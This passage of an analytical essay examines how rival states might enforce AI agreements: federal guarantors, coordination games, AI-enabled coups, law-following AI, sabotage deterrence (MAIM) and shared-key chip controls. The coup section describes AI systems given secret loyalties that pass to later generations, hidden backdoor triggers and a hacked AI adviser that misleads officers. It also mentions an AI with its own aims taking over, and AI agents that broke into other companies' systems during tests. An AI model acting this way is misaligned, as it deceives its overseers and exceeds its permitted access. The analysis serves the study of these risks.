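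Adding members widens the range. Among ten equal powers of strength 10, a guarantor of strength 25 can defeat any two together, but three could stop it if it turned on them, even if the other seven did nothing. This is in tension with the earlier result that small groups find it easiest to cooperate without a centre. The United States and China have a good chance of keeping an ordinary bargain by themselves because there are only two of them. But if they cannot keep a bargain by themselves, having only two members also makes a safe guarantor hard to find, because they would have to trust each other to unite against it, and they needed a guarantor because they distrusted each other.

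Other countries and perhaps some firms could add to the resistance, but only if they were strong enough to matter. In the five-power example, D and E each change the upper limit by only 10 if they stay neutral.

The range of workable guarantor strengths can also be too narrow to use. If A and B might defect together and B would stay neutral against a usurper, the range runs from 65 to 70. Nobody can measure military strength to within a few points, especially when part of it is software that the owner keeps secret. The parties would be guessing whether they had appointed a weak guarantor or a ruler. The power most likely to defect would prefer to err toward a weak one, while a power that fears its neighbours more than the guarantor would accept a strong one.

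The limits also change as the powers' strengths change. If AI doubles A's strength from 35 to 70 while the others stay the same, a guarantor of strength 50 can no longer enforce anything against A. It would need a strength above 70, and B, C, D and E have only 65 combined. Any guarantor strong enough to restrain A could then defeat the other four together, and they would be safe from it only if A chose to defend them.

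## What restrains a guarantor, and what AI does to those restraints

Most federal governments are far stronger than the safe range allows. The United States government could defeat any state, and probably all fifty together, but it has never abolished one. Canada and Australia have kept their provinces and states too. But Hitler's government took over the powers of the German states within about a year of coming to office in January 1933. An explanation of what restrains federal governments has to cover more than the members' military strength, and has to account for failures like Germany's.

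### An army against a militia

In *The Federalist 46*, published in January 1788, James Madison argued that the states could resist a federal army. He estimated that no country could keep more than a hundredth of its people in a standing army, which for the United States meant 25,000 to 30,000 men. Against them the states could send nearly half a million militiamen, led by officers the states had appointed. He also doubted that the army would ever grow that large, because voters would have to elect traitors for years and the states would have to keep supplying a force that could be used against them.

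For seventy years the army stayed well below Madison's ceiling of one hundredth of the population. In 1860 it had 16,000 regulars in a country of 31 million people. The ceiling proved wrong by 1945, when about one American in twelve was in uniform. The proportion has since fallen back below one hundredth. Constituting America's *Federalist No. 46*, a commentary on Madison's essay, puts the active-duty forces at about 1.5 million in 2008–09, or roughly half of one per cent of the population.

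The militia has changed more than the army. Its successor, the National Guard, has around 430,000 members, and regular soldiers outnumber them about three to one. The federal government pays for most of the Guard's training and equipment, and since 1933 its members have also belonged to a federal reserve. The president can take command of a state's Guard, as Eisenhower did in Arkansas. Both sides would have carried muskets in Madison's day, but no governor today has anything to match the federal government's bombers and satellites.

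The states could no longer win the battle that Madison imagined. Ruling a hostile population after a federal victory would still be hard, as American troops found in Iraq after beating its army in a few weeks. That difficulty gives a federal government some reason for caution, but it restrains the government much less than an opposing force sixteen times the size of its own would.

### Knowing when to resist together

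Madison expected any federal encroachment to send "signals of general alarm" to every state. The states would write to one another, agree on a plan and resist together, as the colonies had resisted Britain. This is plausible if the federal government threatens all of them at once, but much less so if it wrongs a few states and leaves the rest better off.

Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats restraining a ruler as a coordination problem. In its game, a ruler can wrong one or both of two groups, A and B, and fails only if both resist. He can therefore wrong A safely as long as B stays passive, and he may pay B to do so.

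*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns payoffs to the game for laboratory experiments. When the ruler wrongs a group, the group loses 6 and he gains 3, with the rest wasted. If he wrongs A alone, he passes 1 of his 3 to B. Suppose also that a group always loses 1 by resisting and that a defeated ruler loses 6. The table shows each party's gain or loss relative to a period in which the ruler respects everyone's rights.

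| What the groups do | Ruler wrongs A and pays B (ruler, A, B) | Ruler wrongs both (ruler, A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both resist | −6, −1, −1 | −6, −1, −1 |
| Only A resists | +2, −7, +1 | +6, −7, −6 |
| Only B resists | +2, −6, 0 | +6, −6, −7 |
| Neither resists | +2, −6, +1 | +6, −6, −6 |

If the ruler wrongs both groups, each wants to resist as long as the other does, since it loses 1 if they resist together and 6 if it submits. A group does better by resisting if it thinks the chance that the other will join in is more than one in six. But both may stay at home because each expects the other to. A constitution that defines the breaches in advance makes this less likely.

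If the ruler wrongs only A, a clear constitution is not enough to restrain the ruler. B gains 1 by staying passive and would do worse by resisting, whether or not A resists. A can foresee this, so A does not resist either.

B has a reason to resist only if it may be the next victim, so a group that feels sure of the ruler's favour will not defend anyone else. Suppose that resisting alongside A now would end the abuse for good, while staying passive would let the ruler wrong one group in every later period. B values each period at 0.9 of the one before, so all later periods together count for nine times as much as the present one. Resisting leaves B worse off by 2 today. If B expects to be the victim in a fraction *r* of later periods, passivity brings it an average of 1 − 7*r* in each, compared with an end to the abuse. B should therefore resist if 9 × (7*r* − 1) is at least 2, which requires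 *r* to be above about 17 per cent.

Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II persecuted the Whigs, who had tried to keep his Catholic brother from the throne, and the rival Tories supported him. The brother became king as James II and turned on the Tories as well. In 1688 leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed what a king could not do, so that both parties would agree on when a king had broken the rules.

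In Germany the states failed to unite against the central government. In July 1932 the chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed the government of Prussia, the largest state, by emergency decree. Prussia sued instead of fighting. Bavaria and Baden joined the lawsuit, but no state did more, partly because the constitution allowed emergency decrees and nobody could be sure that this one was unlawful. The court's ruling left Papen in control of the Prussian police. In March 1933 Hitler's government took over the police in the other states.

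Cason and Mui's experiments suggest that expecting to meet again is a weaker safeguard than Weingast's reasoning implies, because the ruler also remembers who resisted. Players in the ruler's role targeted subjects who had resisted while in favour, and they still played one subject off against the other at least half the time. When Cason and Mui reshuffled the subjects' labels every round, so that the ruler could not tell who had resisted, favoured players resisted significantly more often.

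Communication helped too. In one version the subjects could privately signal to each other whether they meant to resist, and the favoured player's signal mattered most. In Cason and Mui (2015), *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, free conversation raised the rate of successful joint resistance to 58 per cent, from 15 per cent with more restricted messages. In another of their experiments, small groups made each decision, and the rates of abuse and resistance were about the same as for individuals. This gives some support for applying the results to governments, although laboratory subjects don't risk prison for resisting.

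People often don't mobilize to defend a written limit. Research that Sonia Mittal and Weingast cite in an abstract on PolicyEd, an educational website, found that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts sixteen years.

### People who can refuse

A federal government also needs people to carry out its orders. Madison listed ways a state could obstruct an unpopular federal measure without fighting, such as its citizens refusing to work with federal officers and its legislature passing laws to hinder the measure. The federal government still depends heavily on the states. Constituting America counts 14.8 million state and local employees in 2008–09 against 4.3 million federal ones, including soldiers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that Congress cannot order state officers to run a federal programme, so a state that dislikes a federal law can leave its enforcement to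 the much smaller federal workforce.

The economist Roger Myerson explains why this kind of dependence can lead a ruler to accept limits. A leader who wants power needs supporters, who help because they expect a reward. Once the leader has beaten his rivals, he may no longer need his supporters, so they have reason to doubt his promises. A leader bound by a constitution can make more believable promises than an absolute ruler and can attract more support.

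Soldiers' refusals have decided some attempts to seize power, but a refusal stops a ruler only if he can't find someone else to do the job. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow to stop a treaty that would have moved power to the republics. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Two years earlier General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership replaced him and used other units, which killed at least several hundred people.

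### Rivals inside the centre

A week after his essay on the militia, Madison turned to the structure of the federal government in *The Federalist 51*. He wanted the officials of each branch to have the power to resist the others and a personal motive to use it. A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's work, for example, loses importance himself. Voters would choose the House of Representatives, the state legislatures would choose the Senate, and the president would have a veto. Madison thought that dividing power between the federal government and the states, and again within each, gave the people a double security.

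Political parties have weakened this design, because a senator from the president's party may gain more from the party's success than from the Senate's independence. The courts have no troops and rely on other officials to carry out their rulings, but judges can still stop a president. In December 2025 the Supreme Court declined to lift an order that kept Donald Trump from deploying the National Guard in Illinois, and within days he announced that he was withdrawing the Guard.

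Institutional checks and individual refusals often work together. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line fired the prosecutor. Public anger over the firing led Congress to begin impeachment proceedings. Nixon resigned the next August, after the Supreme Court made him hand over his tapes.

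### The 2025 analysis of AI-enabled coups

AI systems that replace soldiers and civil servants would remove many of the people who can now refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the fullest study of this danger, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It describes three ways a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company might use such AI to seize a country.

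- Singular loyalty: a leader openly replaces staff with AI systems that obey him. For example, a military under pressure from a rival might rush out robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict.
- Secret loyalty: an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. An executive might have one generation of AI build the loyalty into the next, until loyal systems run the army's equipment.
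- Exclusive access: a few people keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons better than anyone who might stop them.

Davidson and colleagues have good historical evidence that a small force can take power if other forces don't intervene. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. A plotter would therefore not need to automate a whole army.

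Their technical evidence is thinner. Researchers have trained models that hide a harmful behaviour until a trigger appears, but Davidson and colleagues call such deception basic and easy to discover. They judged in 2025 that nobody could easily slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. The evidence on exclusive access is mixed. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had led a hard test of scientific questions by April 2025, but more than twenty organisations had trained models near the frontier since 2020.

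The rest is conjecture, most importantly about speed. Davidson puts a 40 per cent chance on AI software making three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. A lead of that size would make exclusive access much more dangerous. Davidson and colleagues also say that all three mechanisms need AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. They show how the restraints could fail, but they do not estimate how likely that is or how many leaders would attempt a coup.

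### Each restraint under automation

Madison argued that the number of people a country could spare limited the size of its army. Factories, electricity and money would limit an army of robots. Davidson and colleagues consider a secret build-up by a workforce of machines, which would remove the years of warning that Madison counted on. This is the least convincing of their scenarios, since factories and power plants are hard to hide. They think a company would more plausibly build up ordinary industry first and convert it to weapons when challenged. Cheap drones could also strengthen the members, as they have strengthened Ukraine against a larger army. Automation therefore favours the centre only if the centre controls most of the factories or has much better AI.

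Surveillance is a more immediate threat to joint resistance. In Cason and Mui's experiments, hiding who had resisted made resistance more common. A government that could read everyone's messages would make it less common, and could punish the first group to speak up before a second joined it. An AI system could also mislead people about whether others will resist. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers use and tell them through it that the coup already has the army's support. Each officer then stays passive because he expects the others to.

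AI could also help the members coordinate. State governments could use it to check thousands of federal decisions for breaches and share their findings within hours. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, proposes that legislatures and courts use AI in this way to keep up with an automated executive. Whether this works depends on access to models about as good as the executive's.

AI could weaken a guarantor's dependence on people more than any other restraint. Fisher calls employees who refuse illegal tasks, whistleblowers and soldiers who will not fire on civilians "implicit guardrails", because they act as checks although no law set them up to do so. He is too confident about the soldiers, since troops did fire on civilians in Beijing in 1989. Still, in Myerson's account a ruler accepts limits because he needs supporters to believe his promises. A ruler with an obedient AI workforce would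 have fewer promises to make, and so less reason to accept limits. Davidson and colleagues add that governments funded by taxes on a few AI companies might care less whether their citizens prosper, as some governments with large oil revenues do.

The ruler would then depend on whoever built and maintained his AI systems. A government with a single supplier could end up with an army that answered to the supplier's chief executive. The ruler would also have to trust the AI itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a plotter who used AI to take power could not easily use people to control the AI afterwards, which would make it easier for an AI with aims of its own to take over. That risk might make a careful leader hesitate, but perhaps not a desperate one.

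Courts and legislatures would keep their legal powers under automation, but they rely on officials to carry out their decisions. When a judge orders a department to stop a payment, a civil servant stops it. If AI systems run the department and put the president's instructions first, the order has no effect unless somebody can compel the systems to obey it. Congress would still control the budget, including money for the chips and electricity the systems need, but it would have to use that power before the executive could operate without congressional funding.

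### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

The most direct response is to build refusal into the AI systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that systems used for AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors developed a similar idea, "law-following AI", in 2025. They argue that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when their owner tells them to, and that this matters most for agents doing government work.

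In one respect, such systems could restrain a government better than people do. An official who refuses an order can lose his job, and a general can replace a colonel who refuses with a more willing one. A model has no career to protect, and another copy of it would refuse too.

But copies also fail together. Suppose a coup needs all 20 of its units to take part, and each has a 90 per cent chance of accepting the plotter's legal excuse. If the units decide independently, all 20 accept in only about 12 per cent of cases. If they are copies of one model that respond identically, all 20 accept in 90 per cent of cases. The plotter could also try thousands of excuses on a copy in private before giving the real order. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems may be easier to fool than officers, because they often know less about the wider situation and their operators can feed them false reports.

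Refusal works best against a blatant order, such as one to arrest the legislature. Papen's decree against Prussia was harder to judge, and lawyers argued over it for months. An AI system that refused every doubtful order would be useless in a war, and one that deferred to the government's lawyers would have let Papen proceed. When courts and officials disagree, someone has to decide which of them the system obeys, and that decision is as political as appointing a judge.

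The proposal has made some progress in civilian products. Anthropic's published guidelines tell its Claude models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the guidelines cover its general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit them. AI agents also entered other companies' systems during tests in 2026, which suggests that developers can't yet make their models reliably obey even a plain ban on hacking.

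Military systems are further behind. Davidson and colleagues found that these systems follow instructions, while human operators are responsible for whether those instructions are legal. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using its products. The dispute was over contract terms, not a model's refusal of an order, but it suggests how a government might treat a supplier whose systems did refuse.

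A government that holds a copy of a model can retrain it to obey, so the model's refusal lasts only as long as someone else can prevent the retraining. Davidson and colleagues want armed forces to buy AI from several independent suppliers, and no single person to direct enough military systems to stage a coup. In the example of the 20 units, four suppliers with independent models would cut the plotter's chance of success from 90 to about 66 per cent. That is still far above the 12 per cent he would have with 20 independent human commanders, so it would be safer to keep people in some of the commands.

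## Enforcement shared among the rivals

The guarantor dilemma's first premise, that rivals cannot keep their bargain by themselves, is most plausible when a single breach could win lasting superiority. Two 2025 proposals address this case without placing anyone above the parties. Rivals would rely on their ability to sabotage each other's AI projects in one proposal, and would build rules into AI chips and share the keys in the other.

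### Sabotage as a deterrent

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a form of deterrence in which each state threatens to disrupt any rival's bid for dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

Their argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. A state that alone possessed it might invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals would not believe a promise to use it peacefully, which is Powell's commitment problem again. But they could sabotage the project before it succeeded by hacking its computers or, at worst, bombing its data centres. If every state expects such sabotage, none has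 much reason to attempt the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat is realistic. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

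The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that any nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. A state practising MAIM, however, strikes before a rival's project can produce a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. To make the threats more orderly, they want states to discuss which projects alarm them, set out a range of sabotage from mild to severe, and let each other check what their data centres are doing.

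### How much the threat deters

Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, objected that a state that halts its project loses the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose winning is worth 100 and a state must spend 5 to try. If sabotage takes away only the project, trying is worthwhile unless the rival can stop it more than 95 times in 100. If sabotage also destroys other things worth 20, such as data centres that served ordinary businesses, the rival still has to succeed about 79 times in 100 to deter the attempt.

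Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a state could be so confident. The owner of a wrecked data centre can rebuild it or move the training elsewhere, and future projects may not depend on a few large sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival would have to divert money from research to defence, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. Its response to mild sabotage would also reveal how determined it was. They also make the stronger claim that MAIM would usually prevent bids for dominance. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence promising but think it would slow AI rather than halt it permanently. A delay is valuable if it gives diplomats time to renegotiate as the balance of power shifts, but they would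 still need a bargain that both sides keep.

### Deciding which project to stop

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the critique *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks it could take days or weeks. If he is right, states would have to draw the line much earlier, at work that looks less dangerous.

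The people who build AI disagree about whether such red lines would help. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk behind it. Some self-improvement is also ordinary, because programmers have always used software to improve software. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say that the early stages of the feedback loop are arguably visible already, because AI agents do so much of the coding at AI companies. A state watching for recursive self-improvement may therefore never see a clear starting point.

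Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would meet a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because rivals may have other reasons to leave the grid alone. Everyone also agrees that an attack on a power grid is hostile, whereas training an AI model is normal business, so under MAIM the state making the threat would break the existing norm.

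Norms may change, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes one fear that could change them, which is that a state with overwhelming AI might use it to threaten another country's survival. The paper calls this "trampling". Governments could come to fear trampling while it was still deeply uncertain whether it was technically possible, and they would then be deciding whether to attack based on a guess about a technology nobody had seen.

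### False alarms and hidden projects

Even a clear line would help only if states could see a rival cross it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the things spies can count most easily, such as chips and data centres, are unreliable signs of progress. A better algorithm can be as important as another data centre and is much harder to spot. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed for much less than American companies spent on theirs. The release surprised senior officials in Washington, although American agencies had been following Chinese AI for years.

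If real bids for dominance are rare, even good intelligence agencies are likely to make mistakes. Suppose a rival makes a bid in one year out of fifty, and the agencies recognise nine real bids in ten but mistake ordinary work for a bid in 5 per cent of the other years. In a thousand years they would correctly report 18 of 20 bids and raise 49 false alarms. Nearly three alarms in four would be false, so a state that acted on all of them would mostly be attacking innocent projects. If it waited for more evidence, it would miss more real bids.

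Arnold adds that spying can itself worsen relations, because an agent monitoring a laboratory from inside can also steal its methods. Each side also has a reason to release false information that makes its work look less advanced than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but reply that it endangers any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair reason to prefer MAIM to an unregulated race, but it does not help hold rivals to an agreement, because an enforcer that cannot tell compliance from cheating will punish both.

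### How sabotage could escalate

The American warning about cyberattacks could also deter rivals from carrying out a MAIM threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and leave the American project alone. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American policy as evidence that vague threats can work, but it could protect a bid for dominance as well as the power grid.

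A missile strike would be even more dangerous. Nobody knows how a government would respond to one. It is also unclear whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets if the military relied on their work, a question raised in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles may be the only threat left, a situation they expect would be dangerously unstable. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. But companies have good reason to protect their models from criminals and terrorists, and the same protection would keep out a rival state's hackers.

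Clearer threats might not calm the rivals either. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament of simulated nuclear crises played by AI models. When a Claude model played against itself, the threats were the most credible of any pairing, but the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. One pairing of language models is weak evidence about governments, but it illustrates how two players who each believe the other's threats may both decide to act first. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that states may be quick to attack in a crisis because they fear a first strike, even if the fear is unjustified.

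MAIM avoids the guarantor dilemma because the rivals keep the power to enforce, so no new body can usurp it. But each state judges its own case and relies mainly on force to correct the others. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that, before deploying autonomous weapons, states should establish communication channels that can cope with AI failures. Such channels would also help a MAIM regime, but the states would still disagree about what they saw.

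### Chips with shared keys

Each state could have a veto over the others' computing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call this a "less explosive" version of MAIM. It depends on a security device that is not yet fully developed.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a sealed case around an AI chip, with a small second processor inside that checks what goes in and out. The processor can confirm a fact about the chip's work, such as that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the rest. It can also refuse to run work that breaks a rule. If someone tampers with the case, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the device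 could act as the trusted third party that rival states have been unable to find.

The arrangement that Aarne and Petrie consider simple and workable gives the power to change the rules to a few "approvers", which would be major states or groups of states:

- Every approver has a cryptographic key, and a chip accepts new rules only if all the approvers have signed them.
- Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months. The chip then locks until its owner installs a valid set, so nobody can simply keep the old rules.
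- If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ones.

Another option is a baseline for chips whose rules have expired, which would always allow small-scale computing. It would work like a bill of rights, because no approver could use the system to forbid, say, a small model that criticised its government. The baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the system.

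Requiring joint signatures divides the guarantor's power among the parties. Suppose the five powers from the earlier example each hold a key. A and B together have most of the military strength, but they cannot write a rule against E because they need its signature. Enforcement through chips creates no army that someone could turn on the parties, and an approver acting alone can only withhold its signature. A state that wanted to leave would have to make or buy unrestricted chips, which would give the others time to respond. No country can currently make frontier chips entirely by itself.

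However, the five could agree on any rule they liked for countries without a key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states share a key as a bloc. This would protect them as long as they could agree on when to use it.

Rivals would also have to trust the devices. One possible design would contain two security processors, each made by a different bloc, and would lock unless their outputs matched. Outsiders could rely on it as long as the blocs did not collude. International inspectors would have to watch production, and Aarne and Petrie propose that they take apart or closely test one finished device in a thousand. This would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one compromised device if a state had tampered with 1,000, and a 95 per cent chance if it had tampered with 3,000. But a state that wanted only to smuggle out a powerful model might need to compromise only one device,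 which the sample would almost certainly miss.

### Vetoes, hold-ups and cheating by one side

Requiring unanimity protects each approver from the others, but it also lets the least cautious approver decide how careful everyone is. If four approvers want to ban a dangerous training method and the fifth does not, the chips keep allowing it. AI may also change faster than the approvers can negotiate.

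The approvers could vote instead. If passing a rule took seven of their ten votes, a state would need four to block it alone. The majority might then slow down a type of chip that only the outvoted state used. Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to insist on enough votes for a veto, which would bring back the original difficulty.

Because everyone's chips could shut down if the rules expire, an approver could demand concessions for signing a renewal. Letting fewer approvers extend the old rules weakens this threat but makes cheating easier. If one signature is enough, a state can publicly approve stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If three approvers decide by majority, two can threaten the third.

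If the United States and China are the only approvers, requiring one signature to extend the rules permits secret extensions, while requiring two lets either state shut down the chips of both. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a tamper-proof device that numbers every signature, so that nobody could approve two conflicting sets of rules, but they leave the details to further research. If the device worked, the two states could safely let one signature extend the rules.

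The worst case is one-sided circumvention. Suppose China finds a software flaw that lets it remove the rules from all its own chips at once. American chips would still obey the rules, and the United States could not change those rules without China's signature. The signature requirement, which had protected each side from the other, would prevent the United States from defending itself. Aarne and Petrie say that this possibility alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states.

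They therefore lean towards agreements in which the chips verify what their owners do without restricting it. If China cheated under such an agreement, the United States could abandon the limits the same day. But both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready, so a single breach could start a very fast race.

### A switch that cannot pick favourites

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum founder, proposed a cruder control in a January 2025 essay. Industrial AI machines, but not consumer ones, would contain a trusted chip that kept them running only if three international bodies provided signatures every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would not name a particular machine, so the bodies could not keep one running without keeping all of them running. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent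 for a year or two if AI suddenly became dangerous.

Buterin's switch is all or nothing, so the bodies cannot use it to reward an ally or throttle one country's chips. FlexHEG rules can do either if the approvers agree on them. The switch is therefore harder to abuse, and it is also simpler to check because nobody has to write a rule that separates dangerous computing from harmless computing.

Even under equal treatment, a country whose hospitals and tax offices run on AI would suffer far more from a shutdown than one with few data centres, so a body controlled by the second country could threaten the first. Any one of the three bodies could do this alone, because all three have to sign. A total shutdown is also so expensive that the bodies might hesitate to order one on uncertain evidence. A state with a secret stock of unrestricted chips would gain more from a total shutdown than from a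 narrow rule, because it alone would still be running AI at full strength.

Aarne and Petrie discuss a compromise that keeps the veto but limits the damage it can do. The approvers could stop chips used for AI research while chips that serve hospitals kept working under the baseline. Someone would then have to decide which chips counted as research chips, and that person could favour one side.

### When breaking the agreement pays

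Aarne and Petrie also built a small model of whether rivals would keep such an agreement. Two states have signed, and keeping it is worth 1 to each. If one secretly breaks it, the other eventually finds out and breaks it too, and they race. The race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability *d*, for example a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. Otherwise one of them wins, which is worth *W* to the winner. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If the first defector wins a race that avoids catastrophe with probability *p*, the agreement is stable when

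*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

The main example sets *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 per cent. The agreement then holds as long as *p* is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74. The first defector would need almost three-to-one odds to gain by cheating, and quick detection could plausibly keep its odds below that. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 1 ÷ 1.8, or 0.56, barely better than an even chance.

The report contains an error in a related formula. It gives 1 ÷ *W* as the level of *d* above which defection is never worthwhile, however likely the defector is to win. The correct level is 1 − 1 ÷ *W*, because setting *p* to 1 in the inequality leaves *W* × (1 − *d*) < 1. The two formulas agree only when *W* is 2.

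| Value of winning (*W*) | Highest stable *p* if *d* is 10% | Highest stable *p* if *d* is 30% | Defection never pays if *d* is above | Level printed in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 75% | 25% |

The printed formula predicts too much defection when winning is worth less than 2 and too little when it is worth more. With *W* at 4 and *d* at 30 per cent, a defector with only an even chance of winning would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4, which is more than the 1 it gets by complying, yet the formula implies that nobody would defect. The error does not affect Aarne and Petrie's worked examples, which follow the inequality.

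If two states start out equal, whichever defects first should have at least an even chance of winning. At the two risk levels in the table, the agreement therefore fails whenever winning is worth 3 or more. Aarne and Petrie chose a value of 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cared about little beyond its present position would value winning at close to 1, while one that valued land and resources in proportion to their size would value it at between 2 and 10. Trump's slogan that whoever wins the race wins suggests a high value if he means it, though slogans are poor evidence of what a president would risk.

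The figure for *d* is also uncertain. Aarne and Petrie rely partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raise the figure to 10 per cent because an uncoordinated race would be riskier and because smaller catastrophes also count. The increase is reasonable, but the agreement's stability depends on what the two governments believe, and they may be less worried than the researchers.

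Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that losing a race is probably not as bad as extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a moratorium on superintelligence, allows for a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the losing state stays safe. If such a loss is worth 0.5 in Aarne and Petrie's example, the highest stable *p* falls from 0.74 to 0.61. Racing is more tempting when losing is less bad, so a state that reassures its rival about how it would behave after winning might both calm the fear that leads to a first strike and weaken the agreement.

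### Suspicion

An agreement that passes the test can still collapse if the parties distrust each other. Aarne and Petrie call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each will stay if he is confident that the other will.

Suppose that *W* is 1.5, *d* is 10 per cent and *p* is 0.7, which is below the limit of 0.74. A state that defects alone expects 1.35 × 0.7 = 0.945, a little less than the 1 it gets if both comply. If its rival defects alone, it expects 1.35 × 0.3 = 0.405, and if both defect at once, each expects 0.675. Complying is therefore better by 0.055 if the rival complies and worse by 0.27 if the rival defects. The state should defect once it thinks its rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to do so.

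Faster detection makes the agreement much more stable. If it reduces *p* to 0.6, the state can keep complying unless it thinks the chance of the rival defecting is above 58 per cent. This supports Aarne and Petrie's preference for verification over enforced rules, because a state that can drop the limits as soon as it detects a breach loses less if its rival defects first. By contrast, if a flaw in the chips let the first defector win nine times in ten, defection would be worth 1.35 × 0.9 = 1.215, and the agreement would fail even between two states that trusted each other completely.

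The leader in a race may also refuse to sign an agreement. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, compared with 1 for an equal agreement. Its rival expects only 0.27 from the race, so it would gain by offering the leader concessions worth a little more than 0.08. If both governments thought the chance of catastrophe was 20 per cent, racing would be worth 0.96 to the leader, and it would sign without concessions.

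## An international authority over AI

Rivals that cannot enforce an agreement between themselves can create an authority to enforce it and try to limit that authority's power. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

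### The Baruch Plan

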